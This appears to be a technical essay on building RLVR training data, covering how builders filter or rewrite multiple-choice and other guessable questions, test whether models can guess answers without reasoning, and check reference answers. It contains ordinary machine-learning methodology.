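A model can answer some questions by reciting a definition or formula, even when the answer space is large. Reflection AI's pipeline, which turns science forum posts into questions with short answers, can easily produce such questions. In its example, "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" becomes a question asking what the moment of inertia is. The answer, ½MR², is in introductory mechanics textbooks, so the guessability filter should remove the new question.

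Removing recall items by hand can eliminate more questions than removing guessable formats. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason in physics, started with 178 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. Keeping only exact-match answers, to limit guessing, left 144. Removing questions that didn't need several steps of physical reasoning, such as those testing recall of facts, left 99. In 16 of those 99, the reference answer was wrong or unphysical, which a filter on form can't detect.

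Questions can also reveal their answers by accident, for instance when part (b) states the answer to part (a). For its web-search tasks, Reflection AI looks for leaks by comparing the question's text with the answer and by using a judge model. Comparing text works for long answers, but a short answer such as 2 appears in many questions by coincidence. Short answers therefore need the judge.

### Counting the answers

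To find very common answers, a builder can count how often each reference answer occurs in the pool. If 700 of 10,000 items have the answer 1, a policy that always answers 1 earns the reward on 7% of the pool. If the answers were spread evenly over the integers from 0 to 999, it would earn the reward on 0.1%.

Answers must be normalised before they are counted, so that "1", "1.0", "x = 1" and "2/2" count as the same answer. The same parser that checks answers during training should do this. The count is also an easy way to check the form filters, because any multiple-choice or yes/no items left in the data will put "B" or "Yes" near the top of the list.

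Reflection AI gives 0, 1 and π as examples of unusually frequent answers but sets no threshold. The earlier comparison of working with guessing suggests that, if failed attempts earn nothing, the most common answer's share of the pool should be lower than the solve rate of the hardest items. If a builder keeps items that the model solves once in 16 attempts, those items have a solve rate of around 6%, so a 7% share is too high and 5% would be acceptable.

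Deleting every item whose answer's share is above the threshold removes more items than necessary. Suppose the same pool has 600 items with the answer 0, 650 with 2, 450 with 3, and no more than 350 with any other answer. A 5% threshold deletes the 1,950 items with answers 0, 1 and 2. That shrinks the pool to 8,050 items, which raises the share of the answer 3 to 5.6%, so those items must be deleted too, for a total of 2,400. Keeping 473 items for each of the three most common answers also brings every share below 5%, but deletes only 531 items.

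Complete deletion would also teach the policy that 0 and 1 are never right, although many hard problems have those answers. A cap avoids this and lets the builder choose which items to remove. The limit problem above would be a good candidate for removal, or the builder could rewrite it to ask for the sum of the first n terms.

An answer can have a low share across the whole pool but a high share within one kind of question. If 400 of the 700 items with the answer 1 are among 1,000 questions about limits, always answering 1 is correct on 40% of the limit questions and about 3% of the others. A policy can easily recognise a limit question and keep answering 1 there. Capping the answer 1 at 473 items, chosen at random from the whole pool, would still leave it with a share of roughly 30% among the limit questions. Answers should therefore be counted separately for each topic or question type,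 at least where there are enough items to make the shares meaningful.

### What builders drop and what they convert

Most builders who address guessing agree that two-answer questions are a problem, but they differ on whether to delete multiple-choice items or turn them into open questions. The Kimi Team (2025) excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions for *Kimi k1.5*, then removed other items that a model could guess without reasoning. Mistral rewrote multiple-choice problems for its first reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), and dropped proofs and multi-part problems. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions in *UloRL*.

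Two other reports filter problems by whether their answers can be checked. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rules that remove open-ended prompts without a unique final answer. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) kept 4,325 of about 20,000 competition and puzzle problems, excluding proofs and problems whose answers couldn't be put into a stable format.

| Builder | Year | Forms dropped | Forms converted to open questions | Reason given |
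|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | 2025 | Multiple choice, true/false, proof | – | Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Albalak and colleagues (Big-Math) | 2025 | Multiple choice, true/false, yes/no, multi-part, proof | 47,010 of the multiple-choice items | Lucky choices reward wrong reasoning; proofs and multi-part answers are hard to check |
| *Magistral* | 2025 | Proof, multi-part | Multiple choice | Proofs and multi-part answers are hard to check; open questions are harder and easier to check reliably |
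| Du and colleagues (UloRL) | 2025 | Multi-part, very long answers | Multiple choice, true/false, proof | Models can guess without understanding; incomplete summaries of multi-part answers lose deserved rewards |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 2026 | Open-ended prompts with no unique answer | – | The answer must be unique |
| Sarch and colleagues (Vero) | 2026 | Datasets of yes/no questions | None; multiple choice stays, with one letter as the reference | Limits guessing |
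| *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* | 2026 | Proof, answers with no stable format | – | Answers must be reliably checkable |
| Reflection AI (Beam) | 2026 | Multiple choice, yes/no, the less obvious guessable forms, multiple answers, proof | Forum requests for a proof, derivation or explanation | Models learn to guess instead of deriving the answer |

These reports mostly explain their filters without testing them. Albalak and colleagues did not train a model on their data. Sarch and colleagues come closest to a test, comparing their chosen image datasets with a random sample from all the candidates. On science and mathematics benchmarks, training on the chosen datasets raised scores by 4.6 points on average, while training on the random sample lowered them by 0.2. But they also selected datasets by size and image resolution and inspected about 50 examples from each by hand,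 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of excluding yes/no questions.

### What removal costs

Mathematics has enough problems that losing some to a format filter matters little. Mistral started with 699,000 problems, and its format filter removed 28% of them, leaving 501,000. A difficulty filter then removed problems that were too easy, too hard or probably mislabelled. This cut another 92%, leaving 38,000. Most of the problems removed by the format filter would probably have failed the difficulty filter.

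Removing multiple-choice items shrinks some sources much more than others. More than 80% of the multiple-choice items that Albalak and colleagues found came from Chinese school exams. In a smaller source, drawn from the American AMC and AIME competitions, 73% of the problems were multiple choice, and only 78 of 4,070 passed all the filters. Albalak and colleagues particularly wanted to keep these human-written problems, and they recovered 1,878 by converting them into open questions.

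In medicine, a strict rule against multiple-choice questions could leave almost no training data. The exam questions behind Med-RLVR, for instance, were all multiple choice. *Sage-Med* (2026), which covers training for a medical model that also reads images, keeps multiple-choice questions, but only after checking that the options and the reference label are valid. Builders like to keep these questions because the grader only has to compare one letter. To check a written medical report, one of the other tasks in *Sage-Med*, it has to compare findings, locations in the body, left and right, and negations such as "no fracture".

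A definition as broad as Reflection AI's could remove most of the pathology training set in *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026). Only 40 of its 1,372 questions about microscope images are yes/no, because the builders limited that category after finding that the model already did well on it. But the set also includes 208 questions about the most common cell type, 124 about which range a count falls into, 407 about selecting a region and 205 comparisons. Most of these probably have only a handful of possible answers. Removing all of them along with the yes/no questions would leave 388 items, or 28% of the set.

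Science questions taken from exams have the same problem. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) uses undergraduate questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics for training, all with four options and a single letter as the reference. The researchers had two strong models review each question and removed it if the models disagreed. A human check of samples put the accuracy of the remaining labels at 99.3%. This filter addresses wrong references but leaves the chance of guessing correctly at one in four, because each question still has four options.

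Law is similar. The Multistate Bar Examination, long a standard part of qualifying as a lawyer in most US states, consists of 200 four-option questions. Without the options, a legal question may have several defensible answers, which makes a response harder to check than a numerical answer.

Reflection AI reports that Beam's final pool, after filtering, is 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology, which leaves about 3% for all other sciences. The company doesn't give the mixture before filtering, so the sources may have been just as skewed. Still, the choice of filters for each subject should depend on its supply of problems. A builder with hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can delete every multiple-choice item and lose little. In medicine or law, it makes more sense to label each item by form, delete the yes/no questions that nobody can repair, and keep the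 multiple-choice items for conversion or for better distractors.

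## Testing whether a model can guess the answer without reasoning

Filters based on a question's form miss items like the limit problem whose answer is 1, because nothing in the text marks them as guessable. In January 2025 the Kimi Team described a more direct check in *Kimi k1.5*. A model is asked to guess the answer, and the item is removed if the guess is correct.

### Eight tries without reasoning

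After removing items based on their form, the team ran the test on the remaining short-answer questions. The team gave a model N tries to guess each answer without any chain of thought, and removed the question if any try matched the reference.

*Kimi k1.5* says only that setting N = 8 can remove "the majority" of easily hacked items. It gives no counts and doesn't explain how the team identified those items. Without an independent label, such as a person's judgment after reading the model's solutions, the share removed can't be measured. The paper also doesn't name the guessing model or its temperature (the setting that controls how varied the samples are), and it reports no comparison run without the filter. It is also unclear whether the model wrote eight separate responses or listed eight guesses in one. A list would be the harsher test, because the model wouldn't repeat guesses.

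Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) adopted the guess test in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, citing Kimi for the method. They used it to select mathematics problems for training models that discard older parts of their reasoning as they go. They pooled public collections and removed every problem that small models answered correctly without thinking on any of eight tries. They also removed problems that weak models always solved and problems that strong models never solved. Like the Kimi Team, they don't report how many problems the guess test removed or how it affected training.

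### What eight tries catch

If each try is independent and matches the reference with probability *g*, the test catches an item with probability

$$1-(1-g)^8$$

| Guess rate | Caught by 8 tries | Caught by 32 tries | Tries needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 1/4 | 90% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| 1/10 | 57% | 97% | 29 |
| 1/100 | 8% | 28% | 299 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.8% | 3% | 2,995 |

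Eight tries are about right for catching four-option questions, but the Kimi Team had already deleted those because of their format. The test would miss 43% of the remaining open-ended questions that a model guesses correctly one time in ten, and that guess rate is still high enough to cause trouble on hard problems.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 items has 1,000 with a guess rate of 1/4, 2,000 with 1/10 and 7,000 with 1/100. Removing every item the model guesses correctly at least once in eight tries leaves about 100, 861 and 6,459 of them. The average guess rate falls from 5.2% to 2.4%, but 13% of the remaining items still have a guess rate of 1/10 or more. The test also removes about 541 of the items with a 1/100 guess rate because a guess happened to be right.

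More tries would catch more of the middle group, and so would using several models. Three models with eight tries each would catch 92% of the items with a guess rate of 1/10. But with more tries, the test would also reject more good problems. In Mang and colleagues' experiment, the 64 most likely guesses included the answer to at least a third of the problems on every benchmark. Rejecting all of these problems would discard much of the competition mathematics that builders most want to keep. An N between 8 and 32 seems reasonable for a large pool, with the lower end better where good problems are scarce.

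### Why a benchmark can ignore luck

A single lucky guess removes an item under Kimi's rule. Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *SUREON*, wanted to avoid exactly that. They built questions about surgical videos, mostly multiple choice, and needed to discard those that a model could answer without watching. Their blind test gives a model the question and the options but no video. It asks five times at a temperature of 0.7 and scores the model by its consistency, the fraction of the five answers that are right. If any guesser reaches 3/5, they discard the question. (One sentence in the paper requires more than 3/5, but the formula and the algorithm both use at least 3/5.)

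Asking a model the same question several times distinguishes a shortcut from luck. A model that can spot the right option from its style will choose it most of the time, while a model choosing at random among seven options has only a 2.3% chance of being right at least three times in five. If four models guess at random, the rule discards about 9% of sound seven-option questions. Kimi's rule, applied to the same 20 guesses, would discard 95%.

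This suits a benchmark because every model gets about one question in seven right by chance, and a reader can allow for that. A shortcut is worse because it raises some models' scores by an unknown amount.

In RLVR, lucky guesses do harm even when an item offers no shortcut. A rule requiring at least 4 correct guesses in 8 flags a four-option item answered at random only 11% of the time, and SUREON's rule with one guesser flags it 10% of the time. The two rules fail to flag a yes/no item answered at random 36% and 50% of the time, respectively. A consistency rule would therefore keep most of the four-option items that other builders delete for being guessable.

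Perez and colleagues applied their rule to training data as well as to the benchmark. It removed 100,532 of the 161,667 eligible training questions, or 62.2%. But they trained their model on questions paired with correct answers, and a lucky guess earns no reward in that kind of training. The danger there is that the model learns shortcuts, which the rule is designed to find.

The filter seems to have helped. With the video, a model trained on the filtered set answered 48.2% of the benchmark correctly, against 39.5% for one trained on the unfiltered set, which was more than twice as large. Without the video, the model trained on the filtered set scored lower, at 19.1% against 22.7%, so it relied more on what it saw. The benchmark questions had passed a similar blind test, which may favour the filtered training set, and the filter might have a different effect in reinforcement learning. Still,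 this study directly compares training with and without a guess filter, which neither Kimi nor Muennighoff and colleagues do.

Both rules are useful for an RLVR pool that includes multiple-choice items. Kimi's rule suits the open questions, because it would delete nearly all the multiple-choice items, good and bad. The consistency rule can find the multiple-choice items that a model guesses more often than chance. If a model chooses the right option 70% of the time without solving the problem, requiring 4 hits in 8 flags the item 94% of the time. A model can still guess the remaining items at a rate of about one over the number of options, which no test of this kind will lower.

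### Choosing the guesser

Testing a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on such questions can badly underestimate what a policy will learn to exploit. Perez and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles text and images, four-option questions about videos without showing it the videos. It was right 57.7% of the time, against 25% for chance. When they rewrote the wrong options to resemble the right ones, its accuracy fell to 40.1%. But when they first fine-tuned the same model on the text of such questions, it scored 81.8% on the original options and 78.9% on the rewritten ones, a drop of only 2.9 points.

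The policy in RLVR trains on the pool for the whole run, so the trained guesser better predicts the guess rate the policy will eventually reach. To keep the guessers from memorising the answers, Perez and colleagues split their training videos into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each part. This takes extra training, but it is probably worth doing, at least on a sample, for a pool with many multiple-choice items.

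The result of a guess test depends as much on what the model knows as on how it was trained. "Which enzyme does allopurinol inhibit?" has too many possible answers for anyone to guess xanthine oxidase by chance, but a model trained on a pharmacology textbook will get it right eight times out of eight. The guess test then removes a sound item because the model knows the fact. This loss usually matters little if the aim is to teach reasoning. It may matter more in medicine, where a model can name the common diagnosis for a case immediately and still learn from working through it.

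A strong guesser also does short calculations without writing them down. Asked for the sum of the interior angles of a 17-sided polygon, a large model may answer 2,700 immediately, while a small policy has to work out 15 × 180. Using the large model as the guesser would therefore remove exercises that are useful to the small policy. If the guesser is small and the policy is large, the filter keeps items that the policy can recall. The safest choice is the model about to be trained, or one of similar size. Muennighoff and colleagues did most of their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, so small guessers made sense for them.

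Saving the number of correct guesses, not just whether there were any, helps with these cases. Eight correct guesses in eight attempts suggest recall or an easy problem, while one or two suggest luck. Someone building a dataset with too few medical questions might keep some of the questions guessed every time and drop those guessed only once or twice.

Temperature also affects the result. Suppose that without reasoning a model gives the answer 0 with probability 70%, the correct answer 1 with probability 20%, and 2 with probability 10%. At temperature 0 it answers 0 every time, so eight tries are no better than one. At temperature 0.7 it draws the correct answer about 14% of the time, and a test with eight tries flags the item 69% of the time. At temperature 1 the test flags it 83% of the time. The sensible temperature is the one used for the training rollouts, because the purpose is to find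 out how often those rollouts will guess correctly.

Even then, the test usually gives a lower bound on how guessable an open question is, because it measures guesses made with no work. A rollout can do the easy part of a problem and guess the rest, as in the circle problem. A guesser that hasn't found the circle's centre would probably miss the integer version of that problem in all eight tries.

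### Showing the options without the question

For multiple-choice items, a stricter check removes the question instead of the reasoning. If a model can still pick the right option, the options give the answer away. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). They showed each model 5 to 25 worked examples with the questions removed, then only the four options for each new item.

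In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did significantly better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag was the only one of the three datasets with human-written right answers and model-written wrong ones, and Balepur and colleagues suspect that the models used the difference in style to pick the right answers.

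The researchers then tested possible explanations, starting with memorisation. They gave the question but printed the correct answer beside all four letters, left the options blank, or omitted them. Only a model that remembered the item could name the right letter, and the models hardly ever beat the baseline, so they hadn't memorised the test in its original form. Next, the researchers showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all four together, which suggests that models compare the options with one another, for instance by looking for the odd one out.

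A model might also infer the question from the options. When asked to write the missing question and then answer it, the models scored about as well on ARC and MMLU as they did from the options alone. The researchers read 43 cases in which LLaMA had written an answerable question and chosen the right option, and in 42% of them its question meant the same as the original.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, a study they revised for publication in 2026, moved on to twelve newer models, this time without worked examples. All twelve scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Some of the other results, where chance is 25%, were:

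| Options-only accuracy | ARC, direct answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

If a model gets a four-option question right half the time from the options alone, the question is as guessable as a yes/no question. Reasoning raised options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the models also saw the questions. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

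The reasoning traces show where these scores may come from. One researcher sorted 180 traces on ARC by strategy, and a second independently labelled 20 of them and agreed 93% of the time. In some traces the models relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, dismissed options that were false in themselves, noticed patterns or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. Shallow cues were more common when the model chose wrongly. The traces may not reflect what drove the choice, and Balepur and colleagues treat them as soft evidence. They checked, among other things, that another model could predict the chosen option from the trace.

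One item asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, reasoning that the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong. A builder could use traces to find out which option needs changing, which can't be determined from the number of correct guesses.

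Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly from the options alone isn't always a flaw, because working out the missing question takes skill. That is a fair point about benchmarks, but it matters less for training, where the reward still goes to a response that never used the facts in the question. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, and separately to give the answer directly. GRPO improved accuracy more on complete questions than on options alone. This suggests the rewards didn't mainly teach the model to answer from the options in this experiment, though one small model is weak evidence.

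### Why difficulty filters miss guessable items

Most builders already measure how often a model solves each item, but this pass rate counts lucky guesses as solutions, so it doesn't show which items are guessable. *Kimi k1.5* samples ten answers per item at a fairly high temperature and uses the pass rate to measure difficulty. If a yes/no item is beyond the model and every attempt ends in a guess, the pass rate will be near 50%. The model will pass between three and seven times out of ten in 89% of cases, which makes the item look ideal for training, neither too easy nor too hard.

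A filter that drops items that no attempt solves has the same weakness. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 unsolvable four-option items and 1,000 unsolvable items with a guess rate of 1/1,000. Dropping every item with no passes in ten tries leaves about 944 of the first group and about 10 of the second. Muennighoff and colleagues' rule against items that strong models never solve would let many unsolvable four-option items through for the same reason, which is one reason to run a guess test as well.

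Training doesn't discard these items later either, because 99% of groups of 16 rollouts on an unsolvable four-option item have mixed rewards. At a guess rate of 1/100, only 15% of groups do.

Some sampling schemes make this problem worse. The Kimi Team draws items in proportion to one minus their success rate, so that the model practises what it does badly. An item that the model learns to solve 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1. An unsolvable four-option item stays at a success rate of about 25% through guessing and keeps a weight of 0.75, so the run draws it seven or eight times as often. Any such item that the guess test fails to remove will take up a growing share of training.

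In principle a builder could correct the pass rate for guessing. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$w = \frac{\text{pass rate} - g}{1-g}$$

For a four-option item with a pass rate of 32.5%, this gives a solve rate of 10% if *g* is exactly 1/4. But with ten samples, the standard error of that estimate is about 20 percentage points, twice the solve rate. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 156 full rollouts per item, which is far more compute than eight short guesses, and would still require a value for *g*.

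## Rewriting multiple-choice items as open questions

Rewriting a sound four-option item as an open question can lower its guess rate, because the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it. A guess test can't do this, so the item's guess rate stays at about one in four. Rewriting also lets the builder keep the original problem and answer key, which matters most in subjects where exams supply nearly all the questions.

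The quickest method is to delete the options and replace the reference letter with the text of the correct option. This works for "How many positive divisors does 2,520 have?", whose answer is 48 with or without the options. It fails for "Which of the following numbers is prime?", because any prime is a correct answer without the list. Anyone deleting options with a script should therefore first discard items that depend on them, by searching for phrases such as "which of the following" and "the options below". The search also discards some items that have one correct answer without the options, such as "Which of the following is the derivative of x³?". Recovering those items requires a model to rewrite the question, which takes more compute and can introduce errors.

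### Big-Math's four steps

Albalak and colleagues describe their rewriting pipeline in enough detail to copy, including the prompts. They ran it on the multiple-choice items that their filters had removed from Big-Math, using the open model Llama-3.1-405B for every step.

1. The model extracts the key information and plans the rewrite. It first decides whether the item really is multiple choice, since the filters make mistakes. It then lists the mathematical concept, the quantities and what the question asks for, and plans how to remove the options, how to rephrase the question and what form the answer should take (a whole number, say, or a volume in cm³).
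2. The model writes the open question from this plan. Its instructions are to keep the original final answer, never to produce a proof, and to move any essential information that appears only in the options into the problem statement.
3. The model judges the result. It checks whether the new question still allows only a few answers, whether the rewrite changed, dropped or added information, whether the answer format is clear, and whether a reader could solve the problem without having seen the options.
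4. The model verifies that all the expected parts of the output, such as the answer format and the rephrasing plan, are present.

The fourth step catches incomplete outputs but doesn't involve solving the problem, so it can't detect a wrong answer. To find wrong answers, Albalak and colleagues then took the 88,983 rewrites that had passed the judge and had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each one eight times and the 405B model three times. They dropped the items that the small model solved every time. They also dropped those that neither model ever solved, because they couldn't tell whether these were hard or faulty. That left 48,698 items. Running the original form filters again removed another 1,688, leaving 47,010, about 40% of the 117,018 that the multiple-choice filters had matched.

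| Source | Matched as multiple choice | Rewritten and kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 96,804 | 35,211 | 36% |
| Olympiad problems | 12,688 | 9,019 | 71% |
| AMC and AIME competitions | 2,962 | 1,878 | 63% |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 1,665 | 853 | 51% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,124 | 48 | 4% |
| Orca-Math (synthetic word problems) | 1,277 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Three other sources | 498 | 0 | 0% |

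The tiny yields from MATH and Orca-Math are probably weak evidence about rewriting. In Orca-Math the regular expression matched 1,174 items and the classifier only 111, so most of the items the expression matched were likely open questions already. The Chinese exams may have lost more than the competitions because their problems are easier, and the small model would have solved many of them in all eight attempts. This is a guess, because Albalak and colleagues don't break down the losses by source at each stage.

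Like other difficulty filters, requiring at least one correct solution lets guessable items through. If a failed rewrite leaves three possible answers, eleven random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A sound rewrite that both models solve one time in twenty has only a 43% chance of being kept. The judge and the repeated form filters therefore have to catch the failed rewrites, and adding a guess test would be sensible.

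The rewritten items are hard enough to be useful. Llama-3.1-8B solves 34% of them less than a fifth of the time.

### Two items converted by hand

Even when an item is easy to convert, the open question has to include the information from the options. The following physics item makes sense without its options, but they show the answer's unit, precision and sign.

| Version | Question | Reference |
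|---|---|---|
| Before | A car travelling at 26 m/s brakes uniformly and stops after 80 m. What is its deceleration? (A) 0.33 m/s² (B) 4.2 m/s² (C) 8.5 m/s² (D) 13 m/s² | B |
| After | A car travelling at 26 m/s brakes uniformly and stops after 80 m. Find the size of its deceleration in m/s², to two significant figures. | 4.2 |

The calculation is 26² / (2 × 80) = 4.225. If the new question didn't state the precision, a grading program might reject 4.225 because it doesn't equal 4.2. If it didn't ask for the size, a model could reasonably answer −4.2. A model that omits the factor of 2 still gets 8.5 and no reward, but a model that can't start the problem no longer has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right answer.

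The awkward item is Albalak and colleagues' example of a failed rewrite, with the letters changed. It asks for a comparison, so the options include every possible answer.

| Version | Question | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Let p and q be different positive numbers and let 0 < a < 1. Put u = (p + aq)/(1 + a) and v = (q + ap)/(1 + a). How does pq compare with uv? (A) pq > uv (B) pq = uv (C) pq < uv (D) It depends on a | C |
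| First attempt | Same definitions. Is pq greater than, equal to or less than uv? | Less than |
| Second attempt | Same definitions. Find uv − pq as a single factored expression in p, q and a. | a(p − q)²/(1 + a)² |

The first attempt is essentially what Llama-3.1-405B wrote, and the judge rejected it because three possible answers remained. The item is even easier to guess than a choice among three answers, because a model can try p = 1, q = 3 and a = 1/2, find that uv is about 3.9 and pq is 3, and answer correctly without showing that the result holds in general.

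In the second attempt, a single numerical trial no longer gives the answer. Expanding uv and subtracting pq leaves a(p² − 2pq + q²)/(1 + a)², which factors into the reference answer. The expression is positive whenever p and q differ, so it also answers the original question.

But the new question tests something slightly different. A solver can answer the original in one line by noticing that u and v have the same sum as p and q but lie closer together, so their product must be larger. The rewritten version still requires algebra, even for a solver who notices this. The new reference answer is also an expression, so the checker has to recognise equivalent forms, such as a(q − p)²/(a² + 2a + 1).

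Using specific numbers would make the answer easier to check. With p = 3, q = 10 and a = 1/4, the difference is 196/25, but u is then 4.4 and v is 8.6, so the problem becomes arithmetic. The expression is the better reference answer if the checker can compare expressions reliably.

### Other ways to write the open question

Mistral rewrote its multiple-choice problems as what *Magistral* calls "statement-based problems", to make them harder and verification more robust. *Magistral* gives no prompt or example for the rewriting. No answer is easier to compare than a letter, so by more robust verification Mistral may mean that a matching expression is better evidence of a solution than a matching letter.

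A single item can also produce several open questions. Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *FEVO*, a project at Baidu to train a model for finance, had DeepSeek-R1 build new questions around the individual answer choices. Suppose an exam item describes a machine that costs $120,000, lasts five years and has a scrap value of $20,000, and asks which statement is correct:

- Straight-line depreciation is $24,000 a year.
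- The book value after two years of straight-line depreciation is $80,000.
- Double-declining-balance depreciation in the first year is $40,000.

The second statement is correct. Each of the three statements can become a question that asks for the amount, with the answers $20,000, $80,000 and $48,000.

This suits items that ask which statement is true, which a script has to discard, and it enlarges a small dataset. But the exam's answer key confirms only the $80,000 and marks the other two statements as wrong without giving the right amounts. The rewriting model has to work those out, and any mistakes it makes become wrong reference answers. A careless rewrite could also turn each statement into a true/false question, which raises the guess rate of a four-option item from 25% to 50%.

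Pang and colleagues filtered the new questions with rules and models. They kept a question only if it made a single clear request, had a valid solution and an easy-to-compare reference, and contained all the information needed. A question could still leave out background knowledge, such as the content of a well-known law. About 32,000 questions remained.

For UloRL, Du and colleagues converted multiple-choice items to short-answer form and shortened the reference answers to make checking easier. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026) converted every multiple-choice question in a dataset of problems with images. Their method sorts problems into stages by how often a GPT model answered them correctly in ten tries. Conversion, like filtering by form, should come before any such measurement of difficulty.

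### How rewrites fail

The most obvious failure is a rewritten question that lists no options but still has only a few plausible answers. Albalak and colleagues give their judge an example item that states the coordinates x = (t + 1)/t and y = (t − 1)/t and asks what kind of curve the points lie on. They reject a rewrite that lists the curves as examples and accept one that asks only for the type of curve. Few models would answer anything but line, circle, parabola, ellipse or hyperbola, so deleting the list changes little. Asking for the equation of the curve would work better, because a model that guesses the curve is a line would still have to find x + y = 2, which comes from adding the coordinates.

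Removing the options can also leave several right answers. Another of their examples defines an operation on pairs of numbers, (a, b) * (c, d) = (ac + bd, ad + bc), and asks for the pair (x, y) that leaves (a, b) unchanged. The intended answer is (1, 0), but if a and b are equal, any x and y that add up to 1 also work. The original item has the same flaw, but a solver choosing from five options can see which answer is meant. The rewrite has to ask for the pair that works for all a and b.

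In a third example, the task is to pick the root of x² − x − 6 = 0 from five numbers. Both roots, −2 and 3, are among the options, so the original is faulty. The suggested rewrite is to ask for all the roots in increasing order. That question is sound, but its reference answer has to be "−2, 3". A pipeline that copies the single value from the old answer key would reject every correct response.

Outside mathematics, an answer can be correct but at the wrong level of detail. "What kind of organism is a mushroom?" has an obvious answer when the options are plant, animal, fungus and bacterium. Without the options, a model could answer "a eukaryote" or "a basidiomycete", and both are true of the common mushroom. Naming the level in the question ("To which biological kingdom does a mushroom belong?") removes the ambiguity but leaves only a handful of kingdoms to guess from, so some items should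 keep their options.

A rewrite can also omit information that the solver needs, or give too much away. One of the example rewrites in Albalak and colleagues' prompt concerns a cube in which a distance is "10 units". The original options are in cubic inches, cubic centimetres and cubic metres, so the rewrite asks for the volume in cubic metres, to five decimal places, which nobody can work out without knowing how long a unit is. The item also refers to a drawing that the text doesn't include. Another rewrite, also presented as ideal, asks for the largest possible value of s² for a triangle in a semicircle of radius r, then gives away the answer by asking the solver to prove that s² ≤ 8r². A builder who reuses the prompts should correct these examples, since the model doing the rewriting learns from them what counts as a good rewrite.

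### Right answers that the checker rejects

A correct open answer can be written in more ways than a letter choice, so the checker will reject some correct answers. Du and colleagues note that rules tend to fail to match 27 cm with 0.27 m, or 1/2 with "one half". They trained a model to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Pang and colleagues kept a rule-based check but used a language model to recheck long answers that the rules rejected.

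The earlier formula for random reward errors gives a rough limit on how many correct answers the checker can reject before conversion weakens the training signal. Random guessing among four options leaves 75% of the useful signal. If conversion lowers the guess rate to 1%, the signal is stronger than before as long as the checker rejects fewer than 24% of correct answers. This estimate is optimistic because real rejections aren't random. They depend on the item and on how the response is written. If the reference answer has an unusual form, the checker may reject every correct rollout, and the item then produces no training signal.

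Reflection AI reduces these rejections by repairing the question. It deletes multiple-choice items instead of converting them, but its procedure also suits converted items. A model compares each question with its reference answer and looks for other answers that could be correct, such as those using a different unit, precision, sign convention or synonym. It then rewrites the question so that only the reference is correct, without changing the task or hinting at the value, or marks the item as beyond repair. In the braking item, the model would add "in m/s²", "the size of" and "to two significant figures". A physics question that depends on gravity might also need "use g = 9.8 m/s²".

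After the repair, a model solves the new question several times, and the judge that will be used in training grades the attempts. Another check then looks at the question, the reference and the graded attempts together:

- If several attempts agree with one another and not with the reference, the reference is probably wrong.
- If the judge rejected an answer that is right under another reading, the question is ambiguous.
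- If the judge accepted one answer and rejected an equivalent one, the judge is unreliable.

Failures that fit none of these patterns suggest that the problem is simply hard. Albalak and colleagues couldn't tell hard problems from faulty rewrites, so they had to drop every rewrite that their models never solved.

For its web-search questions, Reflection AI also tests directly for a second defensible answer. It collects the wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly and asks a model whether each one meets the conditions in the question as well as the reference does. If one does, Reflection AI drops the question as underspecified. The same test would catch the mushroom question if some attempts gave "eukaryote".

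*Magistral* and *UloRL* used simpler versions of the agreement check. *Magistral* removed a problem if most of 16 attempts gave the same answer and it differed from the reference, while *UloRL* removed a problem if several strong models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. Both rules can remove problems whose reference answers are correct when the models share a misconception, which is most likely on hard problems.

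### Effects on learning

Du et al. and Pang et al. both trained models on converted questions, but neither trained the same model on the original multiple-choice versions. UloRL raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 70.9% to 82.8% on the 2025 AIME. The test questions were open, like the training questions, but the paper's comparisons vary response length and how the algorithm treats individual tokens, so none of the gain can be credited to conversion.

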